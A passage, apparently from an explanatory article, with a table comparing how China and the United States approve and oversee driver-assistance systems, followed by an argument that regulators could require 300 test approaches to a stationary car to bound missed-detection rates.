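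| China, Level 2 | Government, before sale | Fixed track scenarios, 72 hours on the road and documents | Day, night and low sun, with fog and rain only to test warnings | Data recorder, and new tests after major changes |
| China, Levels 3 and 4 | Government, before sale | Safety case and conformity tests | Depends on the system's operating conditions | Continuing duties on the manufacturer |
| United States | The company | None required by federal law, apart from the coming emergency braking tests | None for Level 2 features such as FSD | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

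Neither of the approval regimes for Level 2 sets a maximum rate of missed detections. The Chinese draft defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably" detect a target but, like Regulation 157, doesn't specify how often it must succeed to count as reliable. An authority could fill this gap without new technology by requiring 300 approaches to a stationary car instead of one. If the test car stopped every time, the authority could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. At five minutes each, the runs would take about 25 hours, compared with the 3,000 that RDW spent on Tesla.
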